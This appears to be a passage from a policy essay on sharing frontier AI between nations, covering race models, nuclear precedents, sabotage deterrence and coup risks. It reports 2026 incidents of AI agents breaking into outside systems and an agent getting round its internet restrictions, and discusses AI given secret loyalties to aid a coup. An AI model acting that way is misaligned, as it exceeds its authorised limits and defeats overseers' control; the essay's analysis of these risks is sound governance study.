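Chips suit a bargain better than most other benefits. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect and count large amounts of compute, that suppliers can withhold it, and that very few companies make the most advanced chips. The leading nation could promise a country a certain number of chips each year as long as that country followed agreed safety rules, and both sides could easily tell whether the chips had arrived. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace plan relies on the same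 feature. Ho and colleagues, in their paper on four possible international institutions, describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy advanced AI and spread it to countries that lacked it. It could help only countries that kept the rules, though Ho and colleagues recognise that it might also spread dangerous technology.

Dennis and colleagues point out that every country gains if all of them follow safety standards, but each may be tempted to ignore the standards to help its own AI industry. A bargain would weaken that temptation by giving a benefit only to countries that follow the standards. They mention Atoms for Peace as a possible model and write that such bargains have succeeded in other fields, although the nuclear record is more mixed than this suggests.

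### Atoms for Peace and the Indian bomb

Under contracts that followed Eisenhower's 1953 offer, the United States and other suppliers provided reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS. The United States sold India the heavy water to run it. Both suppliers required peaceful use, but neither obtained a right to inspect the reactor.

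CIRUS started up in 1960. Like any uranium reactor, it turned part of its fuel into plutonium, which can go into a bomb. In the mid-1960s India opened a plant to extract the plutonium, using a chemical process that the United States had declassified. By 1974 more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers had trained at American nuclear facilities.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking any promise. The idea had some precedent, because the United States had spent years studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days but could not take the reactor back, and India ran it until 2010.

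Historians and political scientists disagree about what Atoms for Peace achieved overall. Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who helped write America's 1978 law on nuclear exports, argued in *Atoms for Peace* (2003) that the programme sped up the spread of weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann supported that view in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) with statistics showing that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme later, especially if they faced military threats. Such help trains people and builds laboratories, which makes a bomb cheaper and more tempting.

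However, Peter Lavoy argued in *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* (2003) that the programme also created international inspections and the expectation that most countries would not build a bomb. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to get the bomb than countries without them. Such programmes attract attention, and a government that depends on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

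Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they studied different things. A power station that burns imported fuel makes a country depend on its supplier, while a research reactor and a thousand trained scientists make it more independent. India had the reactor and the scientists, and the United States also built it a power station at Tarapur, under international inspection. After the 1978 law, the United States largely stopped supplying fuel. India did not turn Tarapur's plutonium into weapons, but it regarded the cut-off as a breach of contract. France took over the fuel supply in 1982.

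Supervised access to AI is more like the imported fuel, while chips and training are more like CIRUS. A leading nation that delivered chips would therefore want the first contract to include inspection rights and a more precise condition than "peaceful use", such as a maximum size for training runs. It would also have less warning than Canada had, because a data centre can switch from civilian to military work in a day, whereas India needed a separate plant and several years to turn reactor fuel into a bomb.

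India might have tested a bomb even without Canadian help, though that help probably saved it years. Its nuclear programme began before Atoms for Peace, and in 1985 it started up a larger plutonium reactor of its own design. If a country received AI chips and later broke its word, it would be similarly hard to tell what it could have done without them.

### Safety knowledge

The leader would benefit from helping other countries stay safe, because an AI accident or a computer virus could cross borders. It could share its methods for testing whether a model is dangerous, its records of accidents, and safeguards such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that spot and block harmful requests. Even rivals already share some safety information. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares data on objects in orbit with China to prevent satellite collisions.

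Some safety knowledge is riskier to share. A description of how someone got around a model's safeguards helps its developers fix them, but it could also help attackers try the same method elsewhere. After the June ban, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to judge how serious such methods are. Foreign safety institutes would also want details of these methods, and the leading nation would have to decide which institutes could keep them secret.

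Methods for making an AI follow instructions are even more sensitive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began largely as safety research but also made models far more useful. The leader could share tests, accident reports and classifiers early, and hold back training methods until it knew how much they added to a model's ability. But if an unsafe foreign project was close to AGI, even a method that made its AI somewhat stronger might be worth sharing to prevent a disaster.

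### The weights

A nation that receives the model's weights can run the AI privately, adapt it to local needs and ignore any later order from Washington. It can also remove the safeguards through further training. Dennis and colleagues warn that a capable model is practically impossible to recall once it has spread widely.

The leader could reduce the risk by waiting before it publishes a model's weights. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, publishing the weights of such a model a year late would add fairly little to the danger. But if the leader has persuaded everyone else to stop building frontier AI, no similar models would exist, and a year-old one could still be the most dangerous thing a criminal could download.

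The leading nation should judge whether a model is safe to share by whether the world has defences against what it can do. Software companies can repair the flaws that a hacking model would find, so its weights may eventually become safe to publish. A model that could design a new disease might remain too dangerous for much longer, because nobody can repair the human body in the same way. Narrow models are easier to release. A system that only reads X-rays or identifies crop diseases would be valuable in a country with few doctors or farm advisers, and of little use to an army.

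MacAskill proposes, "if technically feasible", giving the founding countries pieces of the encrypted weights, which nobody could decrypt unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The countries would then share custody of the weights without sharing use of the AI. The AI would still have to run somewhere in the meantime, so the partners would also need some control over the data centres.

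## How copying and sharing would change the race

Copying and sharing would also affect how carefully countries built their AI. A rival that had copied most of the leader's work might cut corners to overtake it, and the leader might do the same to stay ahead. But a rival that expected to benefit from the leader's success would have less reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model for comparing these effects.

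### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. At a safety level of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%.

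A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's successful AI at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader's is 0.3 higher. The leader can then keep up to 0.3 more safety than the follower and still win. (The model measures the lead in units of safety, so there is no direct way to convert it into months.)

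The follower has two options. It can accept defeat, and its expected payoff is then the leader's safety level multiplied by 1 minus enmity. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below the leader's safety minus the lead. Its own success is worth 1, so its expected payoff is simply that lower safety level. It will accept defeat as long as

leader's safety − lead ≤ leader's safety × (1 − enmity),

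which simplifies to

leader's safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity.

The leader wants as much safety as it can keep without tempting the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level equal to the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.4 from accepting defeat and almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With an enmity of 1, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

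Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and use it to calculate an average risk. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The average lead between two such teams is μ/3, so at enmity e the average risk should be 1 − μ/(3e), provided μ is no larger than e. This agrees with their general result for n teams, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

The general result also shows that more competitors make the race more dangerous, because the top two teams are usually closer together. If μ is 0.6 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 80% with two teams and 90% with five. But in this model the leader's safety depends only on the team in second place, so a middle-power project far behind China would make no difference to an American leader.

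Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity affects the two-team calculation, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A leading nation that wished its rival well would still have to work at a safety level of 0.3 if the rival dreaded its victory.

### Halving the lead and halving enmity

Copying shrinks the lead. Sharing should lower enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to lower it, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. The table shows the chance of disaster if a leak halves the lead, if a sharing deal halves the follower's enmity, and if both happen.

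| | Enmity 1 (no deal) | Enmity 0.5 (sharing deal) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead 0.3 (no leak) | 70% | 40% |
| Lead 0.15 (leak) | 85% | 70% |

The leak exactly cancels the safety gained from the deal, so a government could spend years negotiating a generous sharing agreement and then lose that safety in one theft.

Some kinds of sharing also reduce the lead. The leader can give away medicines or money without helping a rival build AI, but chips would help the rival a lot. In the model, a deal makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger percentage than it reduces the lead. Suppose a delivery of chips halved enmity and cut the lead by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. The risk would be 60%, which is better than no deal but worse than the 40% from a deal that didn't reduce the lead. If the chips cut the lead by two-thirds, the risk would rise to 80%.

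If the follower caught up with the leader, the model would predict certain disaster at any enmity above zero. Each team would keep cutting its safety slightly below the other's until neither had any left. Real developers would not go that far, because they cannot observe each other so exactly and because some precautions, such as training an AI to follow instructions, also make it more useful.

### What the model leaves out

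Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams might be unsure of each other's capabilities, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, or change their behaviour during the race. They also exclude governments that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Teams in the model cannot attack each other or sign a treaty, and nobody can misuse an AI that works.

The model does cover what teams know about each other, which matters for a project that publishes its progress. For two teams and a μ of 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

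| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 75% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 83% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 83% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would change the result. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Frontier developers now test their models constantly, so a government can realistically choose only between secrecy and openness, the last two rows. Openness is safer at the lower level of enmity and makes no difference at the higher one. If capability mattered much more than cutting corners (a high μ), secrecy would be safer. The model therefore only weakly supports openness in an Apollo-style project.

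### When safety advice backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how sharing even safety knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a new technology. Each can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

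In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, the two states can both wait, and will use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both immediately use the most powerful version they have.

Suppose the leader shares a safety method that cuts the danger of each use from 21% to 16%. Two states that would have waited now go ahead, and the overall risk of disaster rises. A much larger improvement would still help, because the added safety could outweigh the extra use.

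Sharing safety advice is more likely to go wrong between states on fairly good terms, because they may be cautious enough to hold back until the technology is a little safer. Bitter enemies may already be using the most powerful systems they have, so making those systems safer would reduce the risk. The leading nation may therefore have more reason to send safety advice to a reckless enemy than to a careful friend. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or try to make a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead.

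In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, copying can also make a race safer when enmity is high and the laggard is close enough to win by gambling. The laggard would otherwise use a system it barely understands, because it expects to lose if it waits. If copying lets it catch up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better. But if enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win, it wouldn't gamble anyway, and catching up adds to the danger.

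In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead never makes the race safer. The results differ because a follower that catches up in that model gains only speed, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it also learns how to use the technology safely. Stafford and colleagues' model fits a country that trains its own researchers and learns the leader's methods. It fits theft less well, because a country that steals model weights gets a powerful system without the experience of building and testing it. The theft could bring a country that had been too far behind close enough to risk safety for a chance of winning.

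Lower enmity never increases the risk in either model, which makes it a safer aim than trying to widen or narrow the gap.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain close to the one Aschenbrenner and O'Keefe propose. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself if each state would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. But when winning is worth a great deal, the pact works only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning anyway, and a leader that is far ahead has little to fear if the laggard refuses. If AI progress accelerates, the period when both sides want such a deal could be short.

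### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival could also attack the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to get superintelligence for itself alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a state that knew this might not try.

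Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), like Katzke and Futerman, begin with the fear that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think a preventive war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly commit not to dominate others.

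Rivals also have the means to attack. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most companies' security is weak, and the supply of AI chips depends on a few vulnerable firms. A rival could start with minor sabotage and escalate to severe attacks, such as missile strikes, if the project continued. Hendrycks and Khoja see the main purpose of such attacks as stopping AI systems from designing their successors with no human involvement, which could lead to superintelligence within months. An Apollo-style project could rule out that kind of research and let foreign inspectors check, but doing so would slow it somewhat.

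One of several criticisms of MAIM comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project for fear of sabotage loses the project, just as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well continue. If sabotage works half the time, a state that continues still gets superintelligence half the time, while a state that stops never gets it.

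Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it then refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what they faced and could "consider sober next steps". This is a good reason to think that sabotage would slow a project, but a much weaker reason to expect peace, since those next steps might include war.

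The rivals also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a rival's chips and data centres are an unreliable measure of its progress, because a leap could also come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed less computing power than they expected. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project and bomb it. If each side expects the other to make that mistake, either may strike first.

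Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They also expect the final stage to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, any such policy requires a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and stop before it is too late. A public project with one budget and a few known sites would be easier to watch than a dozen companies, but also easier to attack.

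Peter Wildeford criticised the theory in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate, because the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough once AI does the research. Whether an attack is likely therefore depends on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence, an unsettled question on which much of the case for racing also depends.

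### Security that frightens rivals

Strong security makes copying harder but can make an attack more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence by sabotage largely requires projects to be secure enough to keep their AI from criminals and terrorists, but open enough that rival states can see their progress and disrupt it. The Level 5 security described earlier would aim to keep rival states out too. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of sabotaging the leader's project or stealing its best models.

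The leading nation could let inspectors see where its chips are and what kind of training is under way without giving them the weights. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend such measures, including verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. The inspectors would have to learn enough to reassure their governments but too little to copy the AI, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible at a working frontier data centre.

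Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to make an attack less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours restraint, assurance and resilience on both sides over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A country that expected to survive in reasonable condition after a rival reached AGI would have less to fear from coming second, and so lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' terms.

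Sharing could make other countries less likely to attack the project. If the leading country helped them repair their software and protect their power grids, they would have less to fear from its AI. Countries that relied on the project for cheap medicines or AI services would also lose these if they bombed it. Other countries might still attack if they thought the leading country was about to gain permanent control over them.

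### Do leaders spend a lead on safety?

A lead makes the race safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Two AI companies slowed down in 2026 after their systems caused trouble.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days after the run resumed, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

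Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's promise to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

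OpenAI had no clear lead when it paused this second time. On 7 September GPT-6 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a widely used index of model ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI was dealing with the September incident. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict almost no caution in such a close race.

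The model has only one disaster, at the end, whereas a company can suffer many smaller ones along the way. After another break-in, OpenAI could have lost customers and faced lawsuits and new regulation, so it had selfish reasons to stop. The pauses are encouraging evidence about accidents that developers notice and that hurt them, but they are weaker evidence about a hidden danger that appears only once, or about a government project that no outside regulator could punish. Most of the pauses also lasted only weeks, and they covered only parts of the companies' work.

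Anthropic's written policy is closer to the model. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A larger lead would make a pause more likely under that policy, but Anthropic would not have to use the lead well.

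States have a worse record in one famous case, the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but Stafford and colleagues write that some concern lasted until the first test in July 1945. By then Germany had surrendered, and the Soviet Union was four years from a bomb. The United States had the kind of lead that supporters of an Apollo-style project hope for, but it did not slow down. However, it was still at war with Japan, and most of the physicists were confident the test was safe.

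### Calls for a slower race

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that step, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

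A company gives up very little of its lead by letting in evaluators. It would give up more under an agreement on speed, and neither company offered to slow down even if the others did not. But evaluators could make such an agreement easier to reach by giving each company better evidence of what the others were doing. The US government was less interested. Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

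The same talks with Xi Jinping, China's president, did produce a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

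The incident channel could still prevent an accidental war. OpenAI's agents probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). If they had probed Chinese military networks instead, the Chinese government might have thought the US government had ordered it. American officials could now quickly explain what had happened, though Chinese officials might not believe them. The September announcement did not commit either country to inspections or a limit on training, so it did little to reduce the fear of a secret project.

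### Four possible cases

Copying affects the risks of misuse and domination differently from the risk of accidents. Each additional state with its own copy of the AI gives criminals another chance to steal it. If each holder had an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of the weights, the yearly risk of at least one loss would be 2% with one holder and almost 10% with five. Supervised access adds less risk, but it still gives more people a chance to get around the safeguards.

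Copying protects best against domination by a single state. A rival with a similar AI could resist the leader, although countries without one might then have two powerful states to fear. Sharing does not give this protection by itself, because a country that depends on the leader's AI may be easier to control, even if it is also richer and safer from accidents.

The table compares the four risks. "Copied" means that at least one rival has its own AI nearly as good as the leader's, and "shared" means that the leader gives other countries benefits but keeps the weights. The percentages come from the earlier example and are useful only for comparing the cases. In that example, copying halves a lead of 0.3 and sharing halves an enmity of 1. The other entries are judgements, and those for sharing assume that other countries believe the leader will keep its promises.

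| Case | Accident | War | Misuse | Domination by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not copied, not shared | High (70%) | High: rivals fear a monopoly and gain nothing from it | Lowest outside the project | Highest |
| Not copied, shared | Lowest (40%) | Lower: rivals have something to lose by attacking | Slightly higher, through supervised access | High: others depend on the leader |
| Copied, not shared | Highest (85%) | Uncertain: less fear of a monopoly, but a closer and more hostile race | High: more places to steal from | Lower, at least for states with a copy |
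| Copied and shared | High (70%) | Probably lowest | Highest: more copies and more users | Lowest |

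## Would the leading nation keep its promises?

Sharing lowers the risks only if other countries believe the leading nation will keep its promises, and they have good reason to doubt it. The nation makes those promises while it needs foreign help, but would have to keep them later, when its AI may have made that help unnecessary. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state may sincerely intend to keep its word but be unable to prove that it will still want to once its position has changed.

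Suppose sharing would cost the leading nation $100 billion a year. Before it has AGI, its partners could do $300 billion of damage a year by withholding chips and researchers, so keeping the promise is cheaper. If AGI reduced that damage to $20 billion, breaking the promise would save $80 billion a year. The partners can foresee this, so they will put little value on the promise unless something other than goodwill supports it. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that the same problem can start wars, because a declining state may prefer to fight now rather than trust a rising one to keep its promises later.

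The leading nation is more likely to keep a promise to share money than a promise to share power. If AGI made it ten times richer, it could give away 1% of its income without much hardship, and might do so out of decency or pride. But keeping a promise to let other countries overrule it would mean giving up more as its AI became more powerful.

### Britain and the American bomb

The closest precedent is Britain's part in the wartime atomic bomb project. British scientists were ahead in 1941, and their government responded coolly when the Americans suggested working together. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Prime Minister Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". Within months the American project had far outgrown the British one, and the United States cut back the information it shared.

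Churchill persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to restore the partnership in August 1943, despite resistance from Roosevelt's advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant, according to the Nuclear Museum. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, bound each country never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would supervise the work, and Bush and Conant took two of the American seats. Britain let the president decide what share of any postwar industrial benefits it would get.

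In September 1944 the two leaders agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. His successor, Harry Truman, signed a new memorandum with Britain and Canada in November 1945 that called for "full and effective cooperation".

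The three governments soon disagreed about what those words meant. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and now deserved help with its plutonium reactors. According to Arneson's State Department summary, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it. Canada's view was closer to Britain's. Stone (1946), a Canadian diplomat, pointed out that his country had given the Americans full information about its own work.

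Congress then barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Attlee had feared the bill would do this, Truman recalled in *Control of Atomic Weapons*. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, moved the work from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the Manhattan Project's rigid secrecy, according to FAS. Civilian control therefore did not help Britain. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before, according to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*.

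The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement when it passed the law. Another encyclopedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, as telling Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." He may have been saying so out of politeness. When a congressional committee learned of the agreement in May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over the American bomb. A month later the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained to the American ambassador, Douglas, that Washington had not honoured the wartime agreements. Douglas answered that the law bound his government.

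Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Under a deal of July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and by late 1947 Britain had far more than it could use while the American programme was running short, so Washington reopened talks. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto and most of its surplus ore in return for an exchange of information in nine areas, which Arneson admits was narrower than Britain wanted.

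The American promise of nuclear cooperation with Britain could fail without any American leader planning a betrayal. A president died, his successor interpreted a vague phrase narrowly, and Congress, which knew little about the promise, passed a law against keeping it. A leading nation that wanted foreigners to trust its promise to share AGI would therefore need precise terms and a vote in Congress. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and the United States restored close nuclear cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. This history supports the middle powers' argument for keeping some AI capability of their own.

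Some of the precedent is encouraging. The United States obtained British consent before it bombed Japan, and it never threatened Britain with the bomb. It also kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat, though it had expected to lose its lead there anyway.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, while Congress was still working on the Atomic Energy Act, the United States offered to hand over control of atomic energy to an international authority. Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. The authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from the uranium mines onwards, and would inspect every country. No state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had.

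The two sides disagreed about who should act first, because neither would make itself vulnerable before the other did. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, and set up controls later. The United States would then have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs.

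The Soviet Union also expected American allies to have a majority in the new authority, and without a veto it could not block their decisions. American behaviour did not build trust. Two days before the first meeting, Australia's foreign minister, Evatt (1946), reported in *Evatt to Chifley* that Baruch was keeping his statement so secret that even friendly governments could only guess its contents. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Even Attlee doubted that international inspectors could control atomic energy, according to DFAT's *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*.

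The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Better terms might not have secured that agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, and historians still disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan that stopped it.

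The failure also hurt Britain. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed the reciprocal sharing of industrial knowledge among its purposes, but only once the world had effective safeguards against destructive use. Without an international agreement, that condition was never met. A version of it is still in American law (govinfo, *Policy of Commission*), although Congress has since added exceptions.

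A leading nation that offered to hand over its AGI later would face the same difficulty over who goes first. It could reduce this difficulty by dividing the transfer into small steps, so that if either side stopped, the other would still be safe. An AI project allows more steps between having the technology and not having it than the bomb did. For example, the nation could admit inspectors, move some of the computers abroad and give partners a veto over the largest training runs.

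### A seizure of power from within

Foreigners might also lose what the nation had promised them if the people who made the promise lost power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. People who stage a coup have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, the plotters would need help from far fewer people.

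They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeyed only him. Someone who worked on the AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that it served everyone normally until it could help whoever it was secretly loyal to seize power. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan the coup, break into military networks and manipulate opponents.

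An Apollo-style project would make the first and third easier, because one government would control the only frontier system and would have little commercial reason to sell it. The paper recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, even when senior officials give the order, and that independent experts search them for secret loyalties. It also recommends giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. For example, a legislature with AI as good as the president's would be more likely to notice an illegal plan. MacAskill's draft treaty similarly limits the AI's values to prevent loyalty to any one country or person, but anyone who controlled the weights could retrain the model without those limits.

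*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes checks inside a national project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block new training runs. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and dissenters could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

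Those checks are better suited to accidents than to coups. In her design, warnings about a dangerous model go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk teams. If the president and the project's director were plotting a coup, the warning would also have to reach Congress, the courts or the press.

### One project or several?

If a single project makes a coup easier, a country might be safer with several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes it as very unclear which is better, but tentatively concludes that one project would be worse because it would concentrate too much power.

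| Question | Argument for one project | Argument for several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | No domestic rival to beat | Regulation can slow a race, and companies also compete to look safe |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips give a longer lead | China may pool its own, and a project founded to beat China will find it hard to pause |
| Theft | Fewer systems to guard, with government help | One prize attracts earlier and stronger attacks, and governments can help companies too |
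| Abuse of power | Formal checks can limit the project | Rivals can expose wrongdoing and have a reason to sell their AI widely |

Forethought's conclusion depends most on the last row. Companies keep competing as long as each wants to survive, but a government can repeal the rules that limit its own project. Forethought has not seen a convincing explanation of what would concretely stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

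Having several projects would also make a secret loyalty easier to catch. If one team of outside experts had a 30% chance of finding it, four independent teams would have a 76% chance. Rival companies would employ such experts anyway and would gladly publish what they found. But four groups of insiders would have the chance to plant a secret loyalty, although each would control only one of four comparable systems.

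MacAskill, also at Forethought, puts more weight on the safety benefits of a monopoly, as long as no single country controls it. Both positions depend mainly on whether anyone can design checks that work. Forethought also suggests ways to combine the two positions. A central project could train and test models, and private companies could then adapt them and compete to sell them. Alternatively, a rule could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the recent pace of progress, the rivals would be about ten months behind.

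### Dividing the key among nine founders

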